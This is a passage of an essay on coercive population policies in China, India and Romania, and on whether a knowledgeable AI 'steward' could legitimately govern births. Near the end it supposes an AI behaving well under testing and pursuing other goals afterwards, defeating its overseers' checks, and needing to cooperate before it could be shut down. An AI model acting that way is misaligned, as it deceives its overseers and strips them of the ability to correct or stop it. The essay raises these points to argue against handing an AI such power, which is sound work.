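The policy reduced the chance of a second child by 16.8 percentage points in cities and 7.5 in the countryside. The reduction was 15.5 points among women who had finished senior high school and 0.8 among illiterate women. Officials could threaten a state employee's job and her child's place at a good school, but they had less leverage over a farmer who could not read.

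The comparison has weaknesses. Minority women also faced some pressure, which would make the true effect larger than 38%. Han women may have been turning to small families faster for other reasons, which would make it smaller. Some younger women in the 1990 census may have had a second child later, so part of the effect could be births that were delayed rather than prevented.

Earlier marriage partly explains why one study finds that fertility did not fall steadily after 1980, even though the other finds that the policy prevented many second births. After 1980 officials neglected the "later" part of the old campaign, and the average age at first marriage dropped by about two years. Women had their first child sooner, which raised the number of births each year even as fewer women went on to have a second child.

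The studies also measure different things. Li and Shi's 38% is a share of the decline in the 1980s, but most of the decline since 1970 happened before then. If about 28% of the whole decline came after 1980, and the one-child rule caused 38% of that part, the rule caused roughly a tenth of the total. This estimate is rough because the 28% comes from total fertility rates and the 38% from second births in a single decade.

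### The claim of 400 million averted births

Chinese officials have long said that the policy prevented 400 million births. Wang, Cai and colleagues trace the number to a study from the late 1990s that the government's birth planning agency sponsored. The study drew a straight line through China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. It counted the whole gap between the line and the actual birth rate as births prevented, which came to 338 million.

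In 2006 the minister in charge of birth planning raised the estimate of births prevented to 400 million and attributed it to all the limits since 1970. By 2009 officials had moved the starting date to 1980, which gave the one-child policy credit for births prevented in the 1970s as well.

China's birth rate fluctuated too much before 1970 to fit a straight line. It fell from 34 per thousand people in 1957 to 18 during the famine of 1961, then jumped to 43 in 1963. It is also implausible that Chinese parents would have kept having children at nearly the old rate while the country grew rich. Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits.

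| | Births per 1,000 people in 1998 |
|---|---|
| China, according to the straight line | 28.4 |
| Average of the 16 countries | 22.0 |
| China, actual | 15.6 |

Half of the supposed effect in 1998 disappears if China would otherwise have followed the 16 countries. Even this may be too generous to the policy, because China's economy grew faster than theirs. From the mid-1980s China's fertility closely resembled Thailand's, which fell without compulsion. (The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar comparison with the Indian state of Kerala.)

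The demographer Daniel Goodkind defended the official figure in 2017. He estimated that the one-child era had reduced China's population by 400 million by 2015, and that all birth limits since 1970 would have averted a billion births by 2060. Wang, Cai and colleagues could reproduce the 400 million figure only by assuming that, without the one-child rule, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year. They also object that the realistic alternative in 1980 was a two-child limit, not an end to all birth planning.

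Goodkind fairly complains that his critics attacked the official figure of 400 million averted births without offering one of their own. Wang, Cai and colleagues answer that any such estimate is unreliable, since small changes in the assumptions make an enormous difference over several decades. But Goodkind's preferred comparison, with Vietnam, gives 257 million averted births by 2005, far short of the official figure. Compulsory limits since 1970 may well have prevented a very large number of births, but the one-child rule alone almost certainly did not prevent 400 million.

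### Missing girls and missing births

Normally, 103 to 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Riley reports that China's ratio has exceeded 120. At that level, about one in eight expected girls is missing from the count because her parents aborted the pregnancy, killed her or hid her from officials.

The 1984 relaxation was partly a response to the killing of girls, but it added to the problem. It gave rural couples whose first child was a girl only one more chance to have a son, and sex-selective abortion became more common from the mid-1980s. Many parents had wanted sons long before the limits, but under a strict limit they could no longer keep trying until they had one.

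China now also has a rapidly ageing population, as expected from the three-generation example. Its leaders hoped that lifting the limits would help, but when they allowed a second child to couples in which one partner was an only child, about 17% of eligible couples applied.

Fang and Liu (2026), in *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline*, studied the effect of allowing all couples to have a second child from 2016. Using a survey of nearly 250,000 women, they compared women who became eligible under the change with women whose eligibility stayed the same. The reform added about one birth a year for every 43 eligible women (0.023 per woman), or roughly 700,000 births a year, 3.8% of the national total. Almost all the increase came from women who already wanted at least two children.

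The government's forecasters were wrong again, this time because they overestimated births after the reform. Wang Feng says in *China is in a muddle over population policy* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2018) that births were 3 to 5 million lower than the family planning agency had projected during the debate over the reform.

The old limits may themselves have reduced the number of children people want. Fang and Liu find that women want fewer children in the places and age groups where fertility had fallen most. On average, women want about 0.4 more children for each sibling they have, so a generation of only children would tend to want small families. These findings are correlations, and expensive housing and competition in education are also correlated with wanting fewer children. Fang and Liu project that the average number of children women want will fall from 1.78 in 2016 to 1.63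 in 2035, while the number of women aged 20 to 40 also shrinks.

The last stage of Song's plan was a slow return to replacement fertility. Mathematically, this is no harder than the first stage. Olsder and Strijbos remark that a population that is too small "can be dealt with equally well". In practice, officials could refuse couples a permit for a second child, but granting permission has had little effect on couples who want only one.

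## Forced sterilization in India, forced births in Romania and voluntary alternatives

India's government tried mass forced sterilization for less than a year before voters removed it from office. Romania's government spent 23 years trying to force the birth rate up. Over the same decades, births fell steeply with little or no force in the Indian state of Kerala and in a group of villages in Bangladesh, which helps show how much difference coercion made elsewhere.

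### How Indian targets turned into force

In 1951 India announced the world's first state programme to limit population growth. At first, clinics advised whoever came, but few people did. In the mid-1960s the central government therefore began giving each state a yearly target and paying people who accepted sterilization or an intrauterine device. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) cites evidence that sterilizations rose when payments were large or harvests were poor, and that most of the men who accepted were poor and illiterate. *India, the Emergency, and the Politics of Mass Sterilization* (Association for Asian Studies) adds that some states had already tried compulsory sterilization.

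In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India. Her government ruled by decree, censored the press and jailed about 140,000 people without trial. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, made family planning his cause and pressed the leaders of state governments for results. In April 1976 the central government announced that states could pass laws making sterilization compulsory if they thought it necessary.

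Officials hardly needed such laws. The states divided their targets among teachers, tax collectors, police officers and other public servants, who often had weekly quotas and could lose their pay or jobs if they missed them. Several states raised the targets they had received before dividing them. If three levels of administration each add a quarter to be safe, an order for 100 operations becomes one for 195.

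| | Target | Sterilizations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 106% |
| India, 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi, 1976–77 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana, 1976–77 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh, 1976–77 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Kerala, 1976–77 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

According to *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, doctors sterilized 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. When states beat their targets, the central government wrote to congratulate them and urge them on, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine.

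Most of those sterilized were men, because a vasectomy is quicker and safer than the operation on women. The rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children. Yet a commission of inquiry under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, later received 110,701 reports of officials forcing an ineligible person to have the operation. That is about one operation in 73, counting only reported cases. The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths.

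Officials found it easiest to pressure people who depended on them. They made sterilization a condition for land, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences and medical care. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* describes the poor and the less privileged castes as the main victims, and Madhyamam's *The Muslim village that bore West-funded forced sterilisation during Emergency* (2025) describes a Muslim-majority village in Haryana where people still remember the campaign. Some public servants also had to produce their own sterilization certificates to keep their benefits.

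### Foreign lenders and experts

The historian Matthew Connelly blames much of this on an international movement for population control. A review of his book *Fatal Misconception* in The New York Review of Books recounts how, when India faced famine in the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson used food aid to make its government meet family planning targets. During the emergency, a Swedish diplomat toured a project that Sweden and the World Bank financed. He admitted that the stories of officials dragging young, unmarried men to be sterilized were true "in far too many cases".

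Madhyamam puts the World Bank's contribution to India's population programme at $66 million, but the Bank's influence did not depend on that sum. The Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976) shows that it had committed $5.8 billion to India, more than to any other country. Its president, Robert McNamara, visited in November 1976, at the height of the campaign. His schedule included a meeting with the family planning minister, and the arrival statement his staff had drafted praised India's economic outlook.

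Foreign lenders made population targets respectable and did far too little to stop the abuse. It is less clear that they caused the 1976 campaign, since Johnson had applied his pressure a decade earlier and the sudden urgency came from Sanjay Gandhi. The reviewer, who considers family planning one of public health's great successes, also objects that Connelly dwells on coercive programmes even though most programmes were not.

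MercatorNet's *The shameful history of population control* quotes Connelly's summary that the fatal misconception was to think "one could know other people's interests better than they knew it themselves". That describes the planners well, but it is too generous a description of a policeman with a weekly quota, who did not need any view about other people's interests.

### The election and the vaccines

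In January 1977 Gandhi called an election and halted the sterilization campaign, and in March she lost. Malkin reported in TIME, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that sterilization had lost her more votes than anything else. Arrests and censorship also gave voters reason to reject her, but Pelras and Renk find that the states with the most coercion were more likely to vote the ruling party out.

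Pelras and Renk's main subject is what happened to children's health care. They measure coercion in each state as

(sterilizations − target) ÷ target,

which is zero for a state that only met its target and about 3.3 for Haryana. They then compare children born after April 1976 with older siblings and with older children in the same village. In a state that doubled its target, the younger children were 17% less likely to receive any vaccine than they would have been in a state that only met it. They were 34% less likely to receive the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which would mean about 6 million fewer children protected.

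The second result is statistically weak because it compares only 16 states, but the first is firmer. Pelras and Renk have no direct measure of trust, but they find no sign that states with more coercion simply offered fewer health services. During a polio epidemic in 2002, some families in northern India still refused the vaccine because they had heard it was a secret way to sterilize their children.

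The campaign also damaged its own cause. Sterilizations fell below a million the following year, and officials afterwards turned mainly to sterilizing women, who had less power than men to resist and faced a riskier operation.

### Romania's ban on abortion

In the mid-1960s, Romanian women relied on abortion more than on any other form of birth control. In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's Decree 770 banned abortion, with exceptions for women over 45, women who already had four children, and cases such as rape or danger to the woman's life. The state also made modern contraceptives very hard to get.

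Fertility jumped from 1.9 children per woman in 1966 to about 3.7 in 1967. It fell to 2.9 by 1970 and was close to two by the early 1980s, as couples found other ways to avoid births, including illegal abortion. The government then tightened enforcement. Doctors examined women for pregnancy at their workplaces, security agents watched hospitals, and childless adults paid a special tax. Fertility rose again, but only to about 2.3.

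The maternal death rate roughly doubled under the abortion ban, from about 85 per 100,000 births in the mid-1960s to about 170 in 1989, mostly because of unsafe abortions. The ban killed an estimated 10,000 women. The new government legalized abortion within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and the maternal death rate halved within a year.

*The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) found that children born just after Romania's ban did worse than children from similar backgrounds born just before it. Without adjusting for background, those born after the ban got more schooling and better jobs on average, because the ban increased the share of births to educated urban women, who had been the most likely to have abortions.

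An invented example shows how both can be true:

| | Births to educated mothers | Their children's schooling | Births to other mothers | Their children's schooling | Average schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 30 | 14 years | 70 | 10 years | 11.2 years |
| After the ban | 90 | 13.8 years | 110 | 9.8 years | 11.6 years |

The average rises even though both groups of children lose a fifth of a year. A steward that judged the policy by the national average would conclude that the ban was good for children.

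Romania's abortion ban was probably still raising births when it ended. *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*, by Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches, reports that monthly births fell by about a third when abortion became legal again, though some of that fall may reflect the arrival of contraceptives and the upheaval of the revolution. The ban seems to have lowered births in the next generation, since people whose mothers had lived under it wanted fewer children themselves.

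Hungary introduced a milder restriction on abortion than Romania's in 1974. Hajdu and Hajdu report in *The long-term impact of restricted access to abortion on children's socioeconomic outcomes* that abortions fell by about 68,000 in a year while births rose by about 30,000, or 19%. Even allowing for births that came the following year, many couples must have avoided having a child in some other way.

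### Kerala and China

In The New York Review of Books in 1994, Amartya Sen distinguished two approaches to population growth. One overrides people's decisions, through the law or by making housing, jobs or medical care depend on family size. The other, which is collaborative, gives people schooling, health care, contraception and economic security, encourages public discussion, and leaves the decision to them. Governments may be equally active in both. Sen also counted moving public money from schools to birth control as overriding, because people then get only the service that suits the government's target.

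His main evidence is a comparison of China with two southern Indian states, starting in 1979, when China was introducing its one-child policy:

| | Children per woman, 1979 | Children per woman, 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 40% |

Kerala was poorer than the average Indian state, but 86% of its women could read, compared with 68% in China. Its infant mortality was about half China's. In China, girls died in infancy at a higher rate than boys, 33 per thousand against 28, while in Kerala the rates were almost equal.

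Starting the comparison in 1979 favours Sen's argument because it leaves out most of China's fertility decline, which came in the 1970s under earlier compulsory limits. The table shows that the one-child policy achieved little that Kerala did not, but it doesn't show whether the same was true of those earlier limits.

Kerala and China also differ in ways unrelated to coercion. Kerala had 29 million people, a long history of educating girls, and many workers who sent money home from elsewhere. A programme that suits it might fail in a poor inland province of China. Sen partly anticipates this objection by looking for whole countries that match China in life expectancy, women's literacy and women's employment. He finds three, and two of them, Thailand and Sweden, had fertility close to China's. Three countries are a small sample, but his reasoning is sound. China's schools and clinics would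 have lowered births even without coercion, so some of the decline credited to coercion was due to them.

Sen also overstates Kerala's freedom when he writes that it lowered its fertility without any state coercion. Kerala missed its target in 1976–77, but it sterilized 206,600 people, almost 1% of its population, under the same emergency as the rest of India. Some of them surely did not choose freely. But Kerala did not keep up the pressure, and its fertility went on falling for years after the emergency ended.

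### The Matlab trial

An experiment in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, tested a voluntary programme more directly. It covered about 200,000 people in 149 villages. From October 1977, workers in half the area visited women at home and offered them a choice of contraceptives, and from 1982 they also provided health care for mothers and children. The other half had only the ordinary government services until 1989, when the programme spread to the whole country. Contraceptive use in the programme villages rose from 5% to 33% in the first 18 months.

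The organizers chose two solid blocks of villages instead of selecting villages at random, so that the programme would not spread from one village to the next. The two areas may therefore have differed from the start, although they were broadly alike in earlier censuses. Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021), in *Thirty-five years later*, followed 1,820 of the women to 2012 and counted all the children they had ever had.

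| Women born | Births each, programme villages | Births each, comparison villages | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | −0.52 |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | −0.67 |
| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | −0.50 |

The programme therefore reduced births by roughly a tenth without fines or threats. But births in the comparison villages fell by 2.9 per woman from the oldest group to the youngest, several times the effect of the programme. Government contraception services, which also reached those villages, caused some of that decline. *The Bangladesh fertility decline* (1999) argues that major social and economic change also played a part, disputing a World Bank claim that family planning could succeed without such change.

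Barham and colleagues found no lasting gain in the women's own health, earnings or savings. Women in the programme villages were in slightly worse health, probably because they had gained weight earlier, which would have helped them when food was scarcer. So the case for such a programme rests mainly on letting women have the number of children they want, and on the mothers' and children's lives it saved in its early years.

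### What payments and childcare add

Raising births by voluntary means seems harder. *Can Policies Stall the Fertility Fall?* (2021), a systematic review by Janna Bergsvik, Agnes Fauske and Rannveig Hart, concentrates on studies that compare parents before and after a reform with similar people it did not affect. More and cheaper childcare tends to increase births. Cash payments do too, but part of the increase comes from couples having children they would otherwise have had later.

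The most encouraging result on childcare comes from Norway. Ronald Rindfuss and colleagues estimated in 2010 that increasing childcare places from none to enough for 60% of young children led the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children by age 35. Norway has kept its generous childcare, but its fertility has since fallen from almost 2 children per woman to about 1.4. It might have fallen further without the childcare.

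Paying people to have children is expensive because most of the money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway. Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies, an American organization that favours larger families, reviewed the research in 2020 and concluded that benefits worth 10% of a household's income raise births by between 0.5% and 4.1%. Suppose such a benefit is 6,000 dollars per birth. At the higher figure, for every 100 births that would have happened anyway, the government pays for 104.1 births to get 4.1 extra ones, or about 152,000 dollars for each extra child. At the lower figure, each extra child costs about 1.2 million dollars.

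The money is not all wasted, because the other parents also receive it and many need it. A government that wants to help families can count any extra births as a bonus, but no voluntary policy is known to raise fertility from 1.2 children per woman to 2.1.

### Failures the coercive programmes share

China's planners were badly wrong about how many people there would be. For India, Malkin's 1977 report mentioned that the country might have a billion people by 2000, and it did, but the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich and others had expected never came. A steward could forecast population far better than any ministry and still misjudge the effects of a larger population.

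India, like China, judged its officials by results that were easy to count. This practice can harm even a voluntary programme. The review of Connelly describes an American-funded clinic in a Haitian slum in the 1980s, whose funders judged it by the number of prescriptions and sterilizations. Staff had little time for women who complained of side effects, and after about a decade only 10% of couples regularly used contraception. An earlier Haitian project that combined contraception with pig farming and small loans had reached 40%.

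India's sterilization campaign fell mainly on the poor, while China's one-child rule most affected educated women in the cities. Both groups depended on the state, whether for irrigation water or for a job. If a sole ruler distributed all income, everyone would depend on that ruler.

Victims of these policies had no independent body to complain to at the time. In India, the Shah Commission heard thousands of complaints, but only after the government had fallen. In 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the victims had ever been compensated, and the ministry's reply mentioned no compensation. India was the only country where voters could end the policy, and its policy was by far the shortest of the three.

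### Where coercion got results

Coercion worked fastest in Romania, where births doubled within a year. No voluntary policy has come close to that. But almost half of the increase in fertility had disappeared by 1970, and the state kept the rest only by policing women's bodies more and more closely.

The strongest case for using coercion to lower births is China in the 1970s, when fertility halved in about a decade. Iran's fertility fell nearly as fast, from about 5.5 children per woman in 1988 to about 2.8 in 1996, with free contraception, compulsory classes for engaged couples and rapid growth in girls' schooling. The one real penalty was a 1993 law that withdrew some benefits from fourth and later children, and by then most of the fall had happened or was well under way. Iran began later, with better contraceptives and more examples to follow, so the same approach might not have worked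 as quickly in China in 1970. Still, Iran is evidence against any steward's claim that force is the only quick way to lower births.

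## Whether knowledge and good will would give an AI authority over births

A steward that forecast accurately and wanted nothing for itself would avoid some of the harm that planners in China, India and Romania caused, but people might still have no duty to obey it. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and says a ruler has legitimacy when it may issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. If a steward with authority told a couple to stop at two children, they would have a duty to stop, but that duty alone would not entitle the steward to fine them or operate on them if they had a third.

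### When people do better by obeying

A defender of the steward can start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that an authority must serve the people who obey it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains this with the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina.

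The board should base its rule on reasons the members already have, such as wanting a well-run marina. It has authority only if members act better on those reasons by following its rules than by judging each case themselves, a condition Raz calls the normal justification thesis. The rule then replaces the reasons the board has already weighed, so a member who weighed the ban against the fun of a slide would lose the benefit of having a board.

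The island with failing wells fits this pattern. Every couple has a reason to leave their children enough water, but no couple knows how many children the others will have or how fast the aquifer refills. If the steward knows both, couples who obey its limit of two children will do better at what they already have reason to do than couples who guess.

A steward might also help people with their private plans. Some people who missed their ideal family size would have come closer if they had known how soon their fertility would decline. A forecast would have told them this and left the decision to them. A command adds something only when people do better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves with the steward's advice. That is rarely true of when to try for a baby, but it can be true when couples share a well and each couple's sacrifice is useless unless others make it too.

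### Helping people by force

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly rejects the view, held by many liberals, that forcing people for their own good is disrespectful. She argues that people reason badly and that the freedom to choose is not worth what they lose by it. She also thinks that letting people do themselves irreparable harm shows less respect for human value than defenders of autonomy claim. The coercion she supports is meant to help people reach goals they already have. For example, a ban on selling cigarettes might leave a smoker who wants a long life better off.

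This kind of paternalism gives little support to birth limits. Conly's limit of one child would stop the many people who want two from having them. Far more people fall short of the number of children they want than exceed it, so a steward that enforced people's own ideals would more often have to raise births than limit them. Her case for limits must therefore rest on harm to others.

Forcing people to have more children for their own good would also be a serious mistake. Suppose a woman of 25 says she wants two children. At 38 she has none, because she took a job abroad and left a partner she did not love. If a steward made her have the two children, it would give that goal more weight than she did. A steward can force people to use better methods and still respect their goals only if those goals don't compete, and having children competes with almost everything else people want.

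### Where deciding for oneself counts more

Raz's second condition, independence, requires that it be better, on the matter in question, to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. A club member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing when the board decides about them, but Placani notes that the condition might fail if the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy.

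Most people would not want a steward to assign them a spouse, even if it could pick happier couples than people pick themselves, because part of the value of a marriage is that each partner chose the other. Having a child is similar, and the parents also have to do the work of raising the child for the next twenty years. A steward that ordered a reluctant couple to become parents would depend on them to devote themselves to a decision they had not made.

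The condition is a comparison, so whether it is met depends on the decision about births. For the choice of whether to become a parent at all, deciding for oneself seems to matter most. But if wells are running dry, much of what is at stake in having a third child is other people's water, and nobody has a special claim to decide alone how much of that to take. The steward could then have authority over the total number of births while couples settled among themselves who had them, for example by trading entitlements to have children.

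Placani doubts that people can always compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for oneself. The two may have no common scale, in which case nobody can tell whether the condition holds. This is awkward for Raz, because critics already complain that his theory justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers that he does limit what an authority may decide, though reluctantly and equivocally. Those limits matter less for an ordinary government, which often fails the first condition anyway. A steward that judged better than people about nearly everything would nearly always meet the first condition, so only the limits would restrain it.

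### Being right and being the boss

Estlund rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. For example, a doctor knows best what is wrong with a patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Since few people ever consent to their government, Estlund looks for a different basis for political authority. He holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The views of mad or vicious people don't qualify, but those of many people who are simply mistaken do. Even if the pope knew God's will, a government could not justifiably coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt what the pope knows. Similarly, even if an AI steward had discovered the ideal population, the discovery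 would not justify its rule while reasonable people doubted it.

Estlund argues that democracy does better on this test because it doesn't require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, provided the trial was fair and trials tend to find the truth. A tax on third births could likewise bind the islanders if they had debated it and voted for it.

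The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and said that some bosses can be legitimate, but not merely because they know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability assumes the value of democracy instead of proving it.

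Anyone who values institutions only for the quality of their decisions will find Caplan's reply hard to reject. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines an argument for replacing general parliaments with single-issue legislatures, and concludes that if the argument worked, it would also support decision-making by advanced AI. Those who want humans to keep the final say need a reason that would still hold if AI made better decisions.

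Estlund's test protects people more from some claims than from others. If a steward had predicted the island's water level correctly for thirty years, nobody could reasonably dismiss its next forecast. But no forecasting record could show that the steward was right to prefer 20 billion fairly happy people to 5 billion very happy ones. Every complete theory of population value has some implication that most people reject, so reasonable people will go on disagreeing. The steward's forecasts could therefore carry great weight in a vote on a birth limit, but people would still need to vote on the target.

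The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, but required warnings about the program's limitations. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads the decision as allowing the program to inform sentences but not determine them. Rost adds that this distinction holds because judges can still form their own opinion. A parliament that could not follow a steward's reasoning might pass whatever the steward drafted.

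Other recent work asks whether law written by AI could be legitimate. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this question from "easy" ones such as accuracy and transparency, which may be difficult in practice but have imaginable solutions. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that theorists neglect the question of what entitles anyone to make automated decisions, or confuse it with other questions, such as whether the public accepts those decisions. Even if a steward allocated births fairly and had public support, the question of what entitled it to do so would remain.

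### The kind master

A slave with a kind master can do as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, concludes that people are unfree in a choice whenever someone else can interfere with it at will, even if that power is never used. He imagines a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. A steward with unchecked power over births would be such a doorkeeper even if it never limited anyone, because people would still need its permission to have children.

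Pettit also distinguishes penalties, which replace an option with a worse one, from rewards that people can refuse, which add an option and leave the old one in place. By this standard, a steward that only offered parents grants would not be interfering with them, but it would still dominate them if it could switch to fines whenever it chose.

Pettit's remedy is to give people equal shares of control over whoever makes the laws. People who dislike a law can then attribute it to bad luck rather than suspect that someone hostile or indifferent imposed it on them. A couple who lost a vote on taxing third births could see the tax that way. Pettit also thinks the law should protect only liberties that everyone can exercise at the same time, and these need not include a right to have any number of children. His theory could therefore allow birth limits, provided the people subject to them control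 the body that sets them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with having a master, which for Kolodny is mainly being another person's inferior. An artificial agent has no place in a human social hierarchy, so nobody could rank below it, and its rule might be less insulting than a king's. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers that people in servitude complain above all about the master's power over them. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable. His argument would also support the steward only if no human controlled it. If a company could rewrite the steward's instructions, the islanders would be subject to the people who ran the company.

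On Pettit's view, the islanders would have grounds to complain about the steward's power even if the steward would never use it. A more practical objection is that they could not be certain it never would.

### Checking the steward

Raz's theory requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. As Viehoff (2016) explains in *Authority and Expertise*, this matters because obeying an expert to make up for one's own poor judgement achieves nothing if one is equally poor at recognizing experts. In a society with many religions and philosophies, people also have reason to trust different experts. A devout couple and a secular ecologist would probably not choose the same steward to advise them on family size.

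People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can sometimes judge the expert by results, as legislators judge a central bank by the inflation rate. Rost argues that this would not work for a vastly more capable AI, because it could influence the measures people used. Birth policy is especially hard to judge by results because they take so long to appear. A one-child rule, for example, might cause its worst shortage of workers only after most of the adults who approved it had died.

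Researchers can't yet verify an AI's good will by looking inside it. Rost's April 2026 review reports that they can now pick out individual features in the workings of commercial AI models, but that this does not explain the models' decisions. Weaker overseers can only partly supervise stronger systems. An AI might also behave well while researchers test it and pursue other goals afterwards. Good behaviour in tests is therefore some evidence of good will, but far too little to justify giving a system irreversible power over births.

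Ordinary institutions manage without such proof because several checks back each other up. A central bank publishes its reasoning and answers questions from legislators, and its leaders can be replaced when their terms end. If three independent checks each miss one serious error in five, all three will miss the same error only one time in 125. Rost argues that with a far more capable AI the checks would tend to fail together, since each depends on the overseers' ability to understand what the AI is doing. In the worst case, all three would miss the same errors, and one in five would still go undetected.

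Shutting the steward down would also require its cooperation, unless its designers had made resistance impossible. Rost recalls the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took emergency power in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. A dictator who stayed on would have faced other Romans who could damage his reputation and career, but a steward might face no comparable threat.

Rost finds that even an AI that sincerely tries to carry out a limited mandate has basic failures on four of six tests of good government. Better design might fix two of them, the tendency to take on more and more tasks and the risk that one breakdown spreads. The other two are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or free themselves from its domination, and Rost thinks these need new political theory. Rost admits that existing institutions don't pass all six tests either, so these failures do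 not prove that a steward would govern worse than a parliament. But a steward's subjects might have no way to remove it, whereas Indian voters could remove the government that had sterilized millions of them.

Even a steward that started out good might not stay good. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that any ruler's values lose their clear meaning as its success transforms the world, and that a sole ruler with no external enemy would eventually split into rival factions. Its conclusion that no sole ruler could last is too confident, because it rests largely on analogies with human minds and states. But its point about values is a good one, since a steward told to protect "the family" would have to decide what that meant once people lived for 500 years.

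Some emergencies could still justify accepting these dangers. If an easily built weapon could destroy humanity, Bostrom and colleagues think it might be worth favouring a path that gave one actor enough power to stabilize the world. The case for concentrating power in this way is stronger for the copying of digital minds than for human births, because population growth through births gives decades of warning.

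### What people would want if they knew more

A steward might claim that its subjects would consent if they understood the situation. Estlund defends a limited version of this idea, which he calls normative consent. Suppose a friend who has often helped you asks you to help clean her garage under her direction, and it would be wrong of you to say no. Estlund thinks you can't escape the duty by wrongly refusing, so you are under her authority as if you had agreed.

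By the same reasoning, islanders who wrongly refused to let anyone protect the wells might still have a duty to obey a limit. *Democratic Authority* argues that this kind of consent supports democracy. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that it can establish political authority at all, and adds that if it could, it would favour better-informed procedures over democratic ones, which would support the steward's claim to authority.

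Normative consent would give the steward only limited authority, because it creates duties without permitting force. Estlund says that if you wrongly refuse to lend someone your car, they still may not take it. A person's body surely has at least as much protection as a car, so the islanders' wrongful refusal would not permit the steward to sterilize them.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious form of hypothetical consent called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and the more narrowly it steered the future, the wider the agreement it would need. This avoids making today's opinions permanent. In 1980, for example, many educated people expected mass famine and might have voted for harsh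 birth limits that they would later have regretted.

People's wishes about births might never agree. Better information can correct a false belief about famine, but a monk and a mother of nine may disagree even though both are well informed. If they still disagreed after every correction, Yudkowsky's rule would require the AI to leave the matter alone. How people are informed might also affect what they conclude. Someone who spent a year with happy large families and then a year in a crowded slum might end up wanting something different from someone who did the reverse, and the steward would have to choose the order.

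Hypothetical consent is most convincing when the person cannot be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would almost certainly agree, but should ask one who is awake. The steward cannot ask future generations, but it can ask the couples whose births it wants to limit. If it believes they would accept a limit once they knew about the wells, it can tell them. Refusal would then be evidence against its prediction, while agreement would be good evidence for it only if the steward had informed them without manipulating them. That is hard to establish when the steward argues so much better than they do.

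### Which past failures a steward would avoid

| Failure of past policies | Would a wise, incorruptible steward avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong population forecasts | Mostly, though it would still have to predict how people respond to its own policies |
| Models that left out suffering | Yes, but it might still decide that the benefits were worth the suffering |
| Officials who chased quotas | Yes, if it needed no officials |
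| Pressure on people who depended on the state | No, if everyone depended on the steward |
| Missing girls | Only by also preventing parents from choosing a child's sex |
| Lost trust in medicine | Uncertain, because people would know it could sterilize them secretly |
| No independent body to hear complaints | No, unless humans kept the power to overrule it |
| Births that stayed low after limits ended | Uncertain, because permission does not make people want children |

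A ruler's wisdom and honesty help most in preventing mistakes and abuse by subordinates, and least with people's dependence on the ruler and inability to appeal the ruler's decisions, which come from the ruler's position. Removing human officials would also remove the leniency they sometimes show.

### A painless contraceptive default

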